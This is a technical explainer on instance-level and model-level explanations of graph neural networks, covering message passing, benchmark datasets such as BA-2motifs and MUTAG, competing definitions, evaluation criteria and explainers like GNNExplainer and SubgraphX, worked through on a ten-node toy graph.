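# Instance-level and model-level explanations of graph neural networks: what each is and how to judge it

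## Graph neural networks and the graphs used to test explanations

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as its input. A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join pairs of them, such as the atoms of a molecule and the bonds between them, or the members of a social network and their contacts. The network computes a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each node from that node's data and its neighbours' data. It then uses these vectors to predict a label for single nodes or for the whole graph. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) calls GNNs the default model for data with relational structure, with uses from antibacterial drugs to weather forecasting, and lists explainability among the constraints that determine whether people adopt them.

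People can't interpret the vectors a GNN computes, so explanations of GNNs usually take the form of graphs. An instance-level explanation marks the part of one input graph that led to one prediction, and a model-level explanation shows a pattern the network has learned across its whole dataset. Judging either kind requires some knowledge of how a GNN turns a graph into a prediction, and of the few datasets researchers use to test explanations.

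### A toy graph

Ten nodes are enough to illustrate most of the ideas.

```
      5
     / \
    1---2
    |   |
    4---3---6---7---8---9---10
```

Nodes 1 to 5 form a house, made up of the ring 5-1-4-3-2-5 and the edge 1-2 under the roof. Nodes 6 to 10 form a tail attached to node 3. The graph has eleven edges, six in the house and five in the tail.

A computer stores such a graph as two tables. The adjacency matrix has one row and one column per node, with a 1 where an edge joins the two nodes and a 0 elsewhere, so row 3 here has a 1 in columns 2, 4 and 6. The feature matrix has one row per node, which holds the node's features, such as the chemical element of an atom or the age of a person. When nodes carry no data, researchers often give them all the same value, as in the toy graph, where every node has the single feature 1. Renumbering the nodes reorders both tables but doesn't change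 the graph, so a GNN should still give the same answer.

### Message passing

Most GNNs work by message passing, a scheme that Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, distilled from at least eight earlier models. Each node starts with its feature vector. In every layer of the network, each node gathers the current vectors of its neighbours, condenses them into one, and combines the result with its own vector to get a new one. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write layer $k$ for a node $v$ as

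$$a_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{AGGREGATE}^{(k)}\left(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\right), \qquad h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{COMBINE}^{(k)}\left(h_v^{(k-1)}, a_v^{(k)}\right)$$

where $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, $h_v^{(k)}$ is its vector after $k$ layers, and $h_v^{(0)}$ is its feature vector. The order of the neighbours makes no difference to the aggregate. All nodes share the same two functions, which is why one trained network accepts graphs of any size.

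Three architectures recur in work on explanations, and they differ mainly in how they combine neighbours' vectors. The graph isomorphism network (GIN), which Xu and colleagues introduced, adds up the neighbours' vectors, adds the node's own vector times $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is fixed or learned, and passes the sum through a small ordinary neural network. The graph convolutional network (GCN) averages the node's vector and its neighbours' vectors, with weights that depend on how many neighbours each node has, then applies one learned linear map and a simple nonlinear function. The graph attention network (GAT) also takes a weighted average, but learns from the data how much weight to give each neighbour.

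A stripped-down GIN shows the arithmetic. Set $\epsilon$ to zero and leave out the small neural network, so that each node's new value is its old value plus those of its neighbours:

| Node | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| After one layer | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 32 |
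| After two layers | 14 | 15 | 14 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 106 |

After one layer, the value of a node is one more than its number of neighbours, so node 4 in the house and node 8 in the tail have the same value. The second layer separates them. Each layer lets a node's value depend on nodes one edge further away. After three layers, the value at node 6, which lies outside the house, depends on all five house nodes, while the value at node 10 depends on no node closer to the house than node 7. In an explanation made of node scores, a high score at node 6 may therefore come from the house.

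If every node starts with the value one, a plain average is also one at every node and in every layer, so it carries no information about the house. GCN gives different values at different nodes because its weights do not add up to one. *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2022) gives the weight between nodes $u$ and $v$ as $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$, where $d$ is a node's number of neighbours plus one. On the toy graph, the first layer (before the learned map) gives about 0.91 at node 10 and 1.08 at node 1. GAT's attention weights at each node do add up to one, so it has the same problem as the plain average. This is probably why *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026), which compared several models on artificial graphs, used node features only for GAT, which needed them to reach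 good accuracy.

To label a whole graph, the network has to merge the node vectors into one. This step, called pooling or readout, is often a sum or an average over all nodes, and a final classifier turns the pooled vector into a score for each class. With a sum, the toy graph gives 106 after two layers. Jeon and Park (2025) point out in *GDLNN* that the pooled vector mixes the features of all nodes and edges, so standard techniques can pick out its important entries but cannot trace them back to any part of the graph. GNNs therefore need their own explanation methods.

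### Subgraphs, motifs and the source of an explanation

A subgraph consists of some of a graph's nodes and some of the edges between them. An induced subgraph consists of some of the nodes and every edge of the original graph that joins two of them. In the toy graph, nodes 1 to 5 induce the house with all six edges. The ring 5-1-4-3-2-5 without the edge 1-2 is a subgraph but not an induced one, because it includes nodes 1 and 2 but omits the edge between them. Proszewska and Siddharth turn every instance-level explanation into an induced subgraph so that they can compare explanations across models. Such an explanation cannot show that some edges between the chosen nodes mattered and others did not.

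A motif is a small shape, such as a ring or a house, that recurs in the data. Motifs matter because a graph's label often depends on its structure when single nodes carry little meaning. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes motifs as building blocks of many complex networks.

Explanations can be post-hoc or built into the model. A post-hoc explainer is a separate procedure applied to a model after training. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced PGExplainer, which scores the edges of a trained GNN's input graphs by their importance to its predictions. Among models with built-in explanations, GAT has attention weights, a self-explainable GNN first selects a subgraph and classifies from that, and prototype networks and graph kernel networks compare the input with patterns learned in training.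 Yuan and colleagues call a model "interpretable" only if it supplies understandable reasons itself, as a decision tree does, and "explainable" if it remains a black box that post-hoc techniques might explain. They concede that usage is not settled, and many papers use the two words interchangeably.

Post-hoc explainers are easier to compare than built-in ones because one can run several of them on the same trained network. A built-in explanation comes with its own network, so comparing two of them also means comparing two networks that may have learned different things.

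### BA-2motifs

Luo and colleagues built BA-2motifs to have a dataset whose right answers are known. Each graph starts from a Barabási–Albert (BA) graph, a random graph that grows node by node, with new nodes more likely to attach to nodes that already have many edges. Half of the graphs then get a house and the other half a five-node ring, and the attached motif determines the class. Luo and colleagues write of 800 graphs in their text and list 1,000 in their table of statistics; later users work with 1,000. The graphs have 25 nodes and about 25.5 edges on average, according to *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026). Node features carry no information. In *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026), for example, every node has the same ten numbers, each 0.1. (The class numbers are not standard either: the house is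 class 0 for Luo and colleagues and class 1 in the *Comparative Study*.)

By construction, the true explanation is the motif, which consists of the five nodes of the house or the ring and their edges. The task is easy. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports 100% test accuracy for a three-layer GIN with sum pooling and every node's initial feature set to 1.

A network that scores 100% may not have learned to recognise houses. A house is a five-node ring with one extra edge. In the toy graph, the sum after one layer equals the number of nodes plus twice the number of edges, which is 32. Deleting the edge 1-2 turns the house into a ring and lowers the sum to 30. If the random parts of the graphs have equal numbers of edges, a network can therefore separate the classes by counting edges. Jeon and Park's results also suggest that a high score doesn't require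 recognising houses. In their tests on BA-2motifs, GIN and GCN both reached 99.8% and GAT 81.2%, but a plain neural network that pools node features without any message passing also reached 99.8%.

Part of the motif can also be enough. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) examined an older dataset in which the task is to label single nodes by their position in a house. The full house led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, but so did the smaller square and triangle inside it. The same could happen in BA-2motifs, where the triangle 1-2-5 would be enough to distinguish a house from a five-node ring, provided that the random part of the graph contains no triangles. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, notes that it is not always clear that the model used the ground truth at all, so an explanation that misses the house may correctly describe a model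 that doesn't use it.

### BAMultiShapes

Azzolin and colleagues made BAMultiShapes to test explanations of a model's general behaviour when the class depends on a combination of patterns. It has 1,000 BA graphs, each with up to three motifs (a house, a grid and a wheel) attached at random positions. A graph belongs to class 1 if it contains exactly two of the three motifs. Plain BA graphs and graphs with one motif or all three belong to class 0.

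The true explanation here is a rule. For a graph in class 1, the rule can easily be shown as a subgraph consisting of the two motifs present. But a graph with only a house is in class 0 because it has neither a grid nor a wheel, and no subgraph of it can show that absence. Highlighting the house would mislead, since houses also appear in class 1 graphs.

The dataset also gives the clearest case of a network that departs from the rule it was supposed to learn. Azzolin and colleagues trained a three-layer GCN on it and broke down its training accuracy by motif combination. The network did well on most combinations but misclassified every graph with all three motifs. Such graphs are rare and none were in the test set, so test accuracy did not reveal the fault. A faithful explanation of this GCN has to put "all three" in class 1, which anyone marking it against the dataset's rule will count as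 an error. With this dataset, one can check whether the explanation or the network is at fault. *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (2025) singles out BAMultiShapes for detailed analysis for this reason, as a rare setting where both the true decision logic and the network's behaviour are verifiable.

### MUTAG

MUTAG consists of real molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, each labeled as mutagenic (causing genetic mutations) or not. Papers use the name for two different datasets. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution* lists MUTAG with 188 molecules of about 18 atoms each and, separately, Mutagenicity with 4,337 molecules. Luo and colleagues use the set of 4,337 and call it MUTAG. The number of graphs is the quickest way to tell which one a paper uses.

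The ground truth for these molecules comes from chemistry rather than from planted motifs. Luo and colleagues take the groups NH₂ and NO₂ as the motifs of mutagenic molecules. They exclude carbon rings, which occur in both classes, and score no explanations for non-mutagenic molecules, which have no motif. This ground truth is much weaker than a planted house. Azzolin and colleagues note that molecules with three or more fused rings also tend to be more mutagenic than those with one or two, and that most earlier work concentrated on finding NO₂. If a network has learned this real chemical pattern, an explanation that correctly identifies the fused rings will score badly.

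The models are also less reliable here. Proszewska and Siddharth report 81.5% accuracy for GIN on MUTAG, and Jeon and Park report 94.0%. If the set has 188 molecules, a gap that large is not surprising, because a test set of one tenth contains about 19 molecules and each one changes the accuracy by about five percentage points. On the larger Mutagenicity set, Jeon and Park's GIN reached 81.0%, so roughly one prediction in five was wrong. For those predictions, the chemically correct answer is a poor guide to what the network did.

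### The idealised classifier

In all three datasets, we know what determines the label but can only infer what the trained network responds to. To remove this uncertainty when working through definitions and tests, we pair the toy graph with an idealised classifier. It outputs "house" exactly when all five house nodes and all six edges between them are present, and "no house" otherwise.

Under this rule, removing node 10 or the whole tail leaves the classifier's answer as "house", but removing any one of nodes 1 to 5, or any one of the six edges between them, changes it to "no house". The correct instance-level explanation is therefore the subgraph induced by nodes 1 to 5, and the correct model-level explanation is a house. Neither the triangle 1-2-5 nor the square 1-4-3-2 is enough for the classifier to answer "house".

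No message-passing network with identical node features can follow this rule on every possible graph. For example, we can rewire two separate houses by removing the edge between nodes 1 and 2 in each and joining node 1 of each house to node 2 of the other. Every node still has the same kinds of neighbours, so GIN, GCN and GAT give the same output for both graphs. But the new graph contains no triangle, and hence no house. Xu and colleagues proved more generally that a GNN of this type can distinguish two graphs only if an older procedure, the Weisfeiler–Lehman test, also distinguishes them.

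## Deciding which kind of explanation you have

The correct instance-level explanation of the toy graph and the correct model-level explanation of the idealised classifier are both a house with five nodes and six edges, so a reader can't tell from the drawing alone which kind it is. The names for the two kinds also vary. Many papers use "local" and "global", while *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) uses "instance-based" and "model-based".

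### Competing definitions

In 2020, Yuan and colleagues distinguished instance-level from model-level explanations by whether they depend on an input graph. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) still describes instance-level explanations as input-dependent. Proszewska and Siddharth define both kinds by their form. In *Generative Explanations for Graph Neural Network* (2023), Chen, Amara and colleagues add a condition on the network's output.

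| Definition | Instance-level | Model-level |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | The features of one input graph that matter for its prediction | An account of the network's general behaviour that refers to no particular input |
| Proszewska and Siddharth | An induced subgraph of the input graph | A graph of the same type as the inputs that captures a broader learned pattern |
| Chen and colleagues | A compact subgraph that the network puts in the same class as the whole graph | A distinctive pattern that is common among the graphs of a class and that the network also puts in that class |

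These definitions can lead to three different judgments of the same small mistake. Suppose an explainer gives high scores to the five edges of the ring 5-1-4-3-2-5 in the toy graph and a low score to the edge 1-2. Yuan and colleagues would call the result an instance-level explanation with an error. Proszewska and Siddharth would take the five nodes and every edge between them, which restores the missing edge and makes the explanation correct. Chen and colleagues would not count the ring as an explanation, because the idealised classifier predicts "no house" when given only the ring. Before trusting a perfect score, it is worth checking whether someone converted the explainer's output before scoring it.

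The disagreements about model-level explanations are larger. Yuan and colleagues tabulated seventeen methods, of which only XGNN was model-level. XGNN trains a generator to build graphs that score highly for a chosen class, and these graphs need not occur in any data. Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, ran it on MUTAG and saw no carbon rings in its graphs for the mutagenic class. On IMDB-Binary, a set of social graphs labelled by film genre, XGNN produced nothing larger than a single node for the action class. A graph that never occurs in the data can be a model-level explanation for Yuan and colleagues, but it fails Chen and colleagues' condition that the pattern be common in the class. Chen and colleagues still list XGNN as a model-level method, so their definition seems to describe what a method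 should produce rather than its actual output.

A graph kernel network compares its input with small trainable graphs, called graph filters, and a further neural network turns the similarity scores into a prediction. A ring-shaped filter may count towards either class, or matter only in combination with another filter. Proszewska and Siddharth accept such a filter as a model-level explanation, but it doesn't fit Chen and colleagues' definition because it belongs to no class.

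That definition also works poorly when a class depends on a combination of motifs, as in BAMultiShapes. A house together with a grid belongs to class 1, but many class 1 graphs have a different pair, so describing the class requires all three pairs. The definition depends heavily on the word "distinctive", which Chen and colleagues don't quantify. A single edge occurs in practically every "no house" graph, and the idealised classifier labels that edge alone "no house". Only the requirement that an explanation be distinctive stops the edge from counting as a model-level explanation of "no house".

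Some explanations of a GNN's general behaviour are not graphs. For a user study, *GnnXemplar* (2025) paired two global explanations of the same GNN, a drawing of a subgraph and a short text. Participants learned from the instructions that a local explanation covers one node and a global explanation covers a whole class of nodes. The short text meets Yuan and colleagues' definition but neither of the other two definitions.

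### What each kind claims

An explanation is easier to test once you write out its claim. For the toy graph, the instance-level claim is that nodes 1 to 5 led to the answer "house". The claim is wrong if the answer changes when we keep those nodes and alter or remove the rest, because something outside them must then have mattered. An explanation with only the triangle 1-2-5 fails this test. An explanation includes too much if we can delete one of its nodes without changing the answer, as we can with node 6. Deletion can mislead when a graph contains two houses, because the idealised classifier still answers "house" after we delete one of them, although either is enough. The network's answers on unrelated graphs are irrelevant to the claim.

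The model-level claim is that the model looks for houses, or more exactly, that it answers "house" if and only if the graph contains a house. A single graph refutes this if it contains a house and the model answers "no house", or if it contains no house and the model answers "house". The example of the two rewired houses shows that, over all possible graphs, the claim is false for every GIN, GCN and GAT with identical node features. It can hold only for a stated range of graphs, such as those that resemble the dataset. On a weaker reading, houses are just one of several patterns that lead to the answer "house", so a graph without a house that gets this answer does not refute the claim. A drawing of a house doesn't show which reading its makers intended.

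A good instance-level explanation does not establish the model-level claim. Suppose a classifier predicts "house" whenever a graph has more edges than nodes. It predicts "house" for the toy graph, which has eleven edges and ten nodes. Nodes 1 to 5 alone have six edges, so removing the tail does not change the prediction, but deleting any one of those five nodes does. The explanation "nodes 1 to 5" therefore passes both checks. However, the classifier also predicts "house" for a square with one diagonal, which has five edges, four nodes and no house. Deleting only edge 9-10 would reveal that the classifier is counting, but removing the whole tail would not. Such a classifier could do well on BA-2motifs, where counting edges may be enough to separate the classes.

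### Criteria for each kind

Some checks need an input graph, others need a set of patterns, and a few work for either kind of explanation. The table combines the criteria of Proszewska and Siddharth, the conditions in Chen and colleagues' definitions, and measures from *PAGE* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2022), a method that searches the training graphs of a class for a shared subgraph.

| Criterion | What one checks | Instance-level | Model-level |
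|---|---|---|---|
| Match with a known answer | Whether the explanation resembles the motif or chemical group that decides the label | Yes | Yes |
| Prediction on the explanation alone | Whether the network puts the explanation itself in the right class | Yes | Yes, if the pattern belongs to a class |
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same explanation | Yes | Yes |
| Size | Whether the explanation is small enough to read | Yes | Yes |
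| Sufficiency for a given input | Whether the answer survives changes to the rest of the graph | Yes | No |
| Necessity for a given input | Whether the answer changes when the marked part goes | Yes | No |
| Robustness | Whether the explanation survives small changes to the input that leave the answer alone | Yes | No |
| Occurrence in the data | Whether the pattern is common in its class and rarer elsewhere | No | Yes |
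| Redundancy within a set | Whether several patterns carry the same information | No | Yes |
| Agreement between the kinds | Whether changing the learned patterns changes the subgraphs | Needs both | Needs both |

A criterion that applies to both kinds of explanation may need a different measure for each. An instance-level explanation and its known answer are parts of the same input graph, so one can count the nodes they share. A pattern learned as a model-level explanation has no position in an input graph, so one has to compare its shape with the known shape.

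Sufficiency needs similar care. In their overview of earlier work, Proszewska and Siddharth say that two model-level methods, D4Explainer and GNNInterpreter, test for sufficiency. A pattern on its own has no surrounding graph to change, so such a test can show that the network recognises the pattern, but not that the pattern accounts for the network's answer on any particular input.

Researchers disagree about whether to judge explanations by size. Proszewska and Siddharth leave size out of their evaluation because a small explanation may omit features the network needed. Yuan and colleagues include it, but recommend comparing explainers only at equal size. All the measures they recommend, including size, score explanations of single inputs, and most later work also evaluates explanations of this kind. Of the nineteen earlier papers in Proszewska and Siddharth's overview, sixteen evaluate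 instance-level explanations, three evaluate model-level ones, and none evaluates both. Longa and colleagues left model-level explainers out of their comparison partly because these differ so much from one another that no common evaluation setting exists. Model-level explanations are therefore often tested less than instance-level ones.

### Borderline cases

Shin and colleagues sort explanation methods by their inputs. A model-level explainer takes a trained network and a class, while an instance-level explainer takes a trained network and an input graph. If the documentation is unclear, you can run the explainer on two different graphs that the network puts in the same class. If the explanation changes with the graph, it is instance-level.

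PGExplainer is instance-level by this test, although it trains one scoring network on the edges of many graphs. It then uses that network to score the edges of whichever graph one wants explained. Yuan and colleagues list it as instance-level but also write that it can give "a global understanding" of the GNN. *Explainable Graph Representation Learning via Graph Pattern Analysis* (2025) also calls it instance-level while noting that it uses global information. ReFine is a similar method that first learns patterns for each class and then tunes them to a given graph. Shin and colleagues argue that these class-wise patterns aren't model-level explanations because they can't appear without an input graph.

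Chen and colleagues found that explainers trained on a whole dataset were generally faster on a new graph than those that must be trained again for each graph. Explainers trained on a whole dataset should also be tested on graphs they never saw in training, and Chen and colleagues held back a tenth of each dataset for this purpose.

A rule that summarises many instance-level subgraphs is a model-level explanation, because it no longer refers to any one graph. For example, one might collect the subgraphs an explainer returns for a thousand graphs, group similar ones, and write a rule such as "class 1 if there is a house and a grid but no wheel". A complete rule is easier to refute than a drawing, because it assigns every graph a class that one can compare with the network's prediction. But any faults in the subgraphs can carry over into the rule, so both need testing.

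Explanations of hidden units are harder to classify. A hidden unit is one position in the vectors a layer computes, so it has a value at every node. Xuanyuan and colleagues took simple conditions, such as "is a carbon atom" or "is next to an oxygen atom", and searched for combinations of them that hold at the nodes where a given unit is active. On MUTAG they found units that detect carbon rings and at least three that more or less detect NO₂. The claim "this unit detects NO₂" covers all inputs, so it is model-level by Yuan and colleagues' definition. But it describes only part of the network and doesn't show how that part affects the answer.

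In the IMDB-Binary network, for example, one unit was active at nodes with at most seven neighbours and pushed the prediction strongly towards action. Another was active at nodes with at most five neighbours and pushed it strongly towards romance. The descriptions are nearly the same but the effects are opposite, so a unit's description needs to include its weight for each class.

Other methods return both a pattern and an example of it. Xuanyuan and colleagues pair each unit's description with a real graph, its nodes coloured by the unit's activity. They choose the graph in which the unit is most active, so the example shows the unit at its clearest and may not be typical. The description is a model-level explanation and the coloured graph is an instance-level one, and each needs its own tests.

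Prototype networks can also mislead, because they store each prototype as a vector but display it as a real subgraph. The subgraph looks like an instance-level explanation but stands for a general pattern. Specialists also classify some methods differently. Chen and colleagues' survey lists D4Explainer as both instance-level and model-level, while Proszewska and Siddharth's overview lists it as model-level only. Jialin Chen is the first author of both the survey and D4Explainer, which is a reason to prefer the survey's classification.

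### The case for each kind

According to Yuan and colleagues, instance-level explanations take more human effort to check, because experts have to look at the explanations for many input graphs, while model-level explanations are few and general. On BA-2motifs, that means checking a thousand subgraphs rather than perhaps two patterns. Instance-level explanations are easier to understand, though, because they are parts of real inputs, whereas a model-level pattern may not exist in any real graph and may mean nothing to a reader. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the two kinds work best together.

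The point about effort applies to looking at explanations but not to testing them. One can check a subgraph against a single graph, but testing the claim "the model looks for houses" takes many graphs with and without houses, including some chosen to try to disprove it. The worry about unreal patterns applies mainly to methods that generate graphs. PAGE avoids it by taking its patterns from the training data, though a subgraph cut from a real molecule need not be a meaningful chemical unit. Xuanyuan and colleagues add that different observers may interpret a bare graph differently, whether or not it is real.

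Shin and colleagues argue for model-level explanations because a deployed network will be given graphs unlike any in its training data, and someone who knows its general behaviour can better predict what it will do with them. However, a general pattern is little help to someone who wants to know why the network flagged a particular molecule, unless they are also shown where the pattern occurs in that molecule.

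### General lists of criteria

Two reviews of explainable AI as a whole offer longer lists of criteria. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 300 papers that introduce an explanation method. One in three relied entirely on anecdotal evidence, such as a few hand-picked examples, and one in five involved users in the evaluation. The review's list of twelve properties, Co-12, includes correctness, compactness, consistency, continuity (similar inputs should get similar explanations) and coherence (agreement with what people already know or expect).

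Co-12 lists properties of explanations in general, so its users have to work out which ones suit a given kind of explanation. *EXCODER* (2026), a study of time series classifiers, tests output-completeness by preserving or deleting the important part of an input, and continuity by varying the input slightly. Both tests start from an input, so they suit instance-level explanations. *EXCODER* measures coherence by the agreement between explanation methods, which is weak evidence because two methods can share a mistake. Proszewska and Siddharth also started from Co-12, but they added the division of its properties between subgraphs and learned patterns themselves.

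Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) take a broader view in *Unifying VXAI*, sorting the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups. They do tie metrics to the type of explanation, but their five types are feature attributions, concepts, examples, simpler substitute models and natural-language explanations. In this scheme, a subgraph from an explainer is a feature attribution, a prototype is an example, a hidden unit's description is a concept, and a set of rules is a substitute model. Graph filters don't fit neatly into any of the five types. Dembinsky and colleagues count 15 groups that apply to all five types, at least with some adaptation, and 19 that apply to only one. They also observe that few metrics have a threshold for a good score.

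They deliberately leave out the division between local and global. They think most metrics can serve either side, since one can measure the change in a single prediction or in accuracy over a dataset, and can average local scores into a global one. The arithmetic is right, but an average over many inputs still describes instance-level explanations. For the edge-counting classifier, a test that keeps only the house would give a perfect average over any number of graphs made of a house attached to a tail, but the claim that the classifier looks for houses would still be false.

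## Getting a subgraph for one prediction

Most instance-level explanation methods give every edge or node of the input graph a score. To get a subgraph, someone then chooses a cut-off and discards whatever scores below it. Judging the subgraph therefore means judging the scores and the cut-off together.

### Scores from gradients

The simplest score for an edge is a gradient, the rate at which the network's output for the predicted class changes with the edge's weight. A single backward pass computes the gradients for all edges. Yuan and colleagues warn that a gradient measures sensitivity, which is not the same as importance. Where the output has levelled off, the gradient is close to zero even for an edge that contributed much to the output.

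Integrated Gradients, a method from outside graph learning, reduces this problem by averaging the gradient along a path from an empty baseline to the actual input. To apply it to edges, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, put a gate $g_e$ on each edge $e$, with 0 for closed and 1 for open. If all gates open together, the score of an edge is

$$\mathrm{IG}_e = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial g_e}(\alpha, \dots, \alpha)\, d\alpha, \qquad \sum_e \mathrm{IG}_e = f(1,\dots,1) - f(0,\dots,0)$$

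where $f$ is the network's output. In practice, software replaces the integral with a finite sum.

If the output of the stripped-down GIN from the toy graph is the sum of the node values after two layers, it equals 106. With all gates closed, every node keeps the value one and the output is 10, so the edge scores must add up to 96. The integral gives each edge a score of four plus the number of neighbours at each end. Edges 1-2 and 2-3 score 10. The other four edges of the house score 9, but so does edge 3-6, which joins the tail to the house. The remaining tail edges score 8, except edge 9-10, which scores 7. The plain gradients at the full graph add up to 148, so they can't be shares of the output.

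This network doesn't detect houses. The edges of the house score highest only because its nodes have more neighbours, but someone expecting a house could easily mistake the high scores for confirmation.

Integrated Gradients needs a differentiable network, and Longa and colleagues note that scoring edges also requires the network to accept edge weights. If it doesn't, one can score nodes instead by increasing their features from zero to their actual values. On the toy graph, each node's score then equals its value after two layers, from 15 for node 2 down to 5 for node 10.

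In a GCN, the result also depends on where the gate enters the computation. Di Mauro and colleagues distinguish between removing an edge, after which the network recalculates its weights, and blocking the message along the edge while all the weights stay the same. In the first GCN layer on the toy graph, node 10 has the value 0.91. Removing edge 9-10 raises this to 1, because node 10 no longer shares its weight with a neighbour, while blocking the message lowers it to 0.5. The two methods can therefore make the same edge appear to push the output in opposite directions. GATv2, a later version of GAT, has the same ambiguity, but a GIN that sums its messages does not.

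### Learned masks

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, proposed searching for a small part of the graph that is enough for the network to make the same prediction. They wanted to maximise the mutual information between the prediction $Y$ and a subgraph $G_S$ with features $X_S$:

$$\max_{G_S}\; H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S)$$

The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty. For a trained network $H(Y)$ is fixed, so the task is to find a subgraph that leaves the network as certain as possible. Trying every subgraph is impractical, since even the eleven edges of the toy graph have 2,048 subsets and 25 edges have more than 33 million. GNNExplainer therefore gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1, known as a soft mask, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. Without its smaller terms, the objective for a predicted class $y$ is

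$$\min_M\; -\log P\big(y \mid A \odot \sigma(M), X\big) + \lambda \sum_e \sigma(M_e)$$

where $A$ is the adjacency matrix, $X$ is the feature matrix, and $\sigma$ turns the adjustable number $M_e$ into the weight by which GNNExplainer multiplies edge $e$. The first term is small when the network still predicts $y$ on the weighted graph. The second is the size penalty. A further penalty pushes the weights towards 0 or 1, and GNNExplainer can learn a similar mask for node features. The step from subgraphs to weights relies on a convexity assumption that neural networks don't satisfy. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this and justify the step by the quality of the results.

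The size penalty determines how much less certain the prediction can become in exchange for a smaller explanation. Ying and colleagues set its weight, $\lambda$, to 0.005 per edge. If the network is almost certain that the toy graph contains a house, dropping the five tail edges reduces the penalty by 0.025. This lowers the total loss only if the probability of "house" stays above about 97.5%. For a "no house" prediction from a differentiable version of the idealised classifier, GNNExplainer would drop every edge, because an empty graph also contains no house.

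GNNExplainer needs a differentiable network and starts over for each graph. Ying and colleagues ran it for 100 to 300 rounds of adjustment in their experiments. Its results also depend on its random starting weights. When Di Mauro and colleagues reran it on the same graph, its edge rankings were often only weakly correlated, and in a separate trial the rankings had not reliably settled after 1,600 rounds.

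PGExplainer has nearly the same objective, but its one scoring network serves many graphs. For an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, Luo and colleagues feed this network the two final node vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$ from the GNN and turn the resulting score $\omega_{ij}$ into a random edge weight:

$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}([z_i; z_j]), \qquad \hat{e}_{ij} = \sigma\left(\frac{\log \varepsilon - \log(1-\varepsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

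MLP is the small scoring network, and $\varepsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1. An edge with a score of 2 gets a weight above 0.5 in about 88% of draws. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ moves the weights closer to 0 or 1. Training reduces the mismatch between the GNN's predictions on the original graphs and on the randomly weighted ones. After training, explaining a new graph takes only one pass through each network.

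But PGExplainer assumes that the choice of one edge doesn't depend on the others, and it needs node vectors from message passing. It also gives the same score to any two edges whose ends have the same vectors. In the stripped-down GIN, nodes 1 and 3 both have the value 14 after two layers, so PGExplainer would give edges 1-2 and 2-3 the same score.

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer both score a mask by the predicted label. *Paradigm Shift of GNN Explainer from Label Space to Prototypical Representation Space* argues that labels carry too little information about graph structure and proposes comparing the GNN's vector for the graph with its vector for the explanation instead.

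### What a soft mask shows the network

A GNN trained on ordinary graphs has processed only edges that are present or absent, but a soft mask gives it edges with weights such as 0.3 or 0.7. Yuan and colleagues call this "introduced evidence", because any weight other than 0 or 1 may add meaning or noise that the input graph did not contain. In a GIN, for example, two edges of weight 0.5 from identical neighbours contribute as much to a node as one full edge. The network may then respond to the weighted graph as it would to a sparser graph that is not part of the input.

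The explainer adjusts the mask by running the network on a weighted graph, and a cut-off then reduces that graph to the final subgraph. The weighted graph may preserve the prediction even if the final subgraph does not, so it is worth running the network on the final subgraph too.

PGExplainer's sampled weights are mostly close to 0 or 1, which greatly reduces the problem. Hard masks, which contain only 0s and 1s, avoid it, but gradient descent can't adjust them directly. Some explainers instead build a hard mask greedily. Causal Screening, for instance, repeatedly adds the edge with the largest effect on the prediction. With the idealised classifier, this gives no guidance at the start, because no edge of the house has any effect until the other five are in place.

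### Searching for a subgraph

SubgraphX returns a subgraph rather than scores. It starts from the whole graph and removes nodes one at a time, which creates a tree of ever smaller connected subgraphs. It searches this tree with Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly explores promising branches, and returns the highest-scoring subgraph below a size that the user sets.

The score is a Shapley value, a measure from game theory. The candidate subgraph is one player, and each remaining node is another. The Shapley value is the average change in the output when the candidate joins, taken over every possible order in which the players can join.

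Suppose the idealised classifier outputs 1 for "house" and 0 for "no house". The subgraph of nodes 1 to 5 always changes the output from 0 to 1 when it joins, so it scores 1. The square 1-4-3-2 changes the output only if node 5 has already joined, which happens in half of the orders, so it scores 1/2. The triangle 1-2-5 changes the output only if nodes 3 and 4 have both already joined, which happens in a third of the orders, so it scores 1/3. The house with node 6 attached also scores 1, so only the size limit can rule it out.

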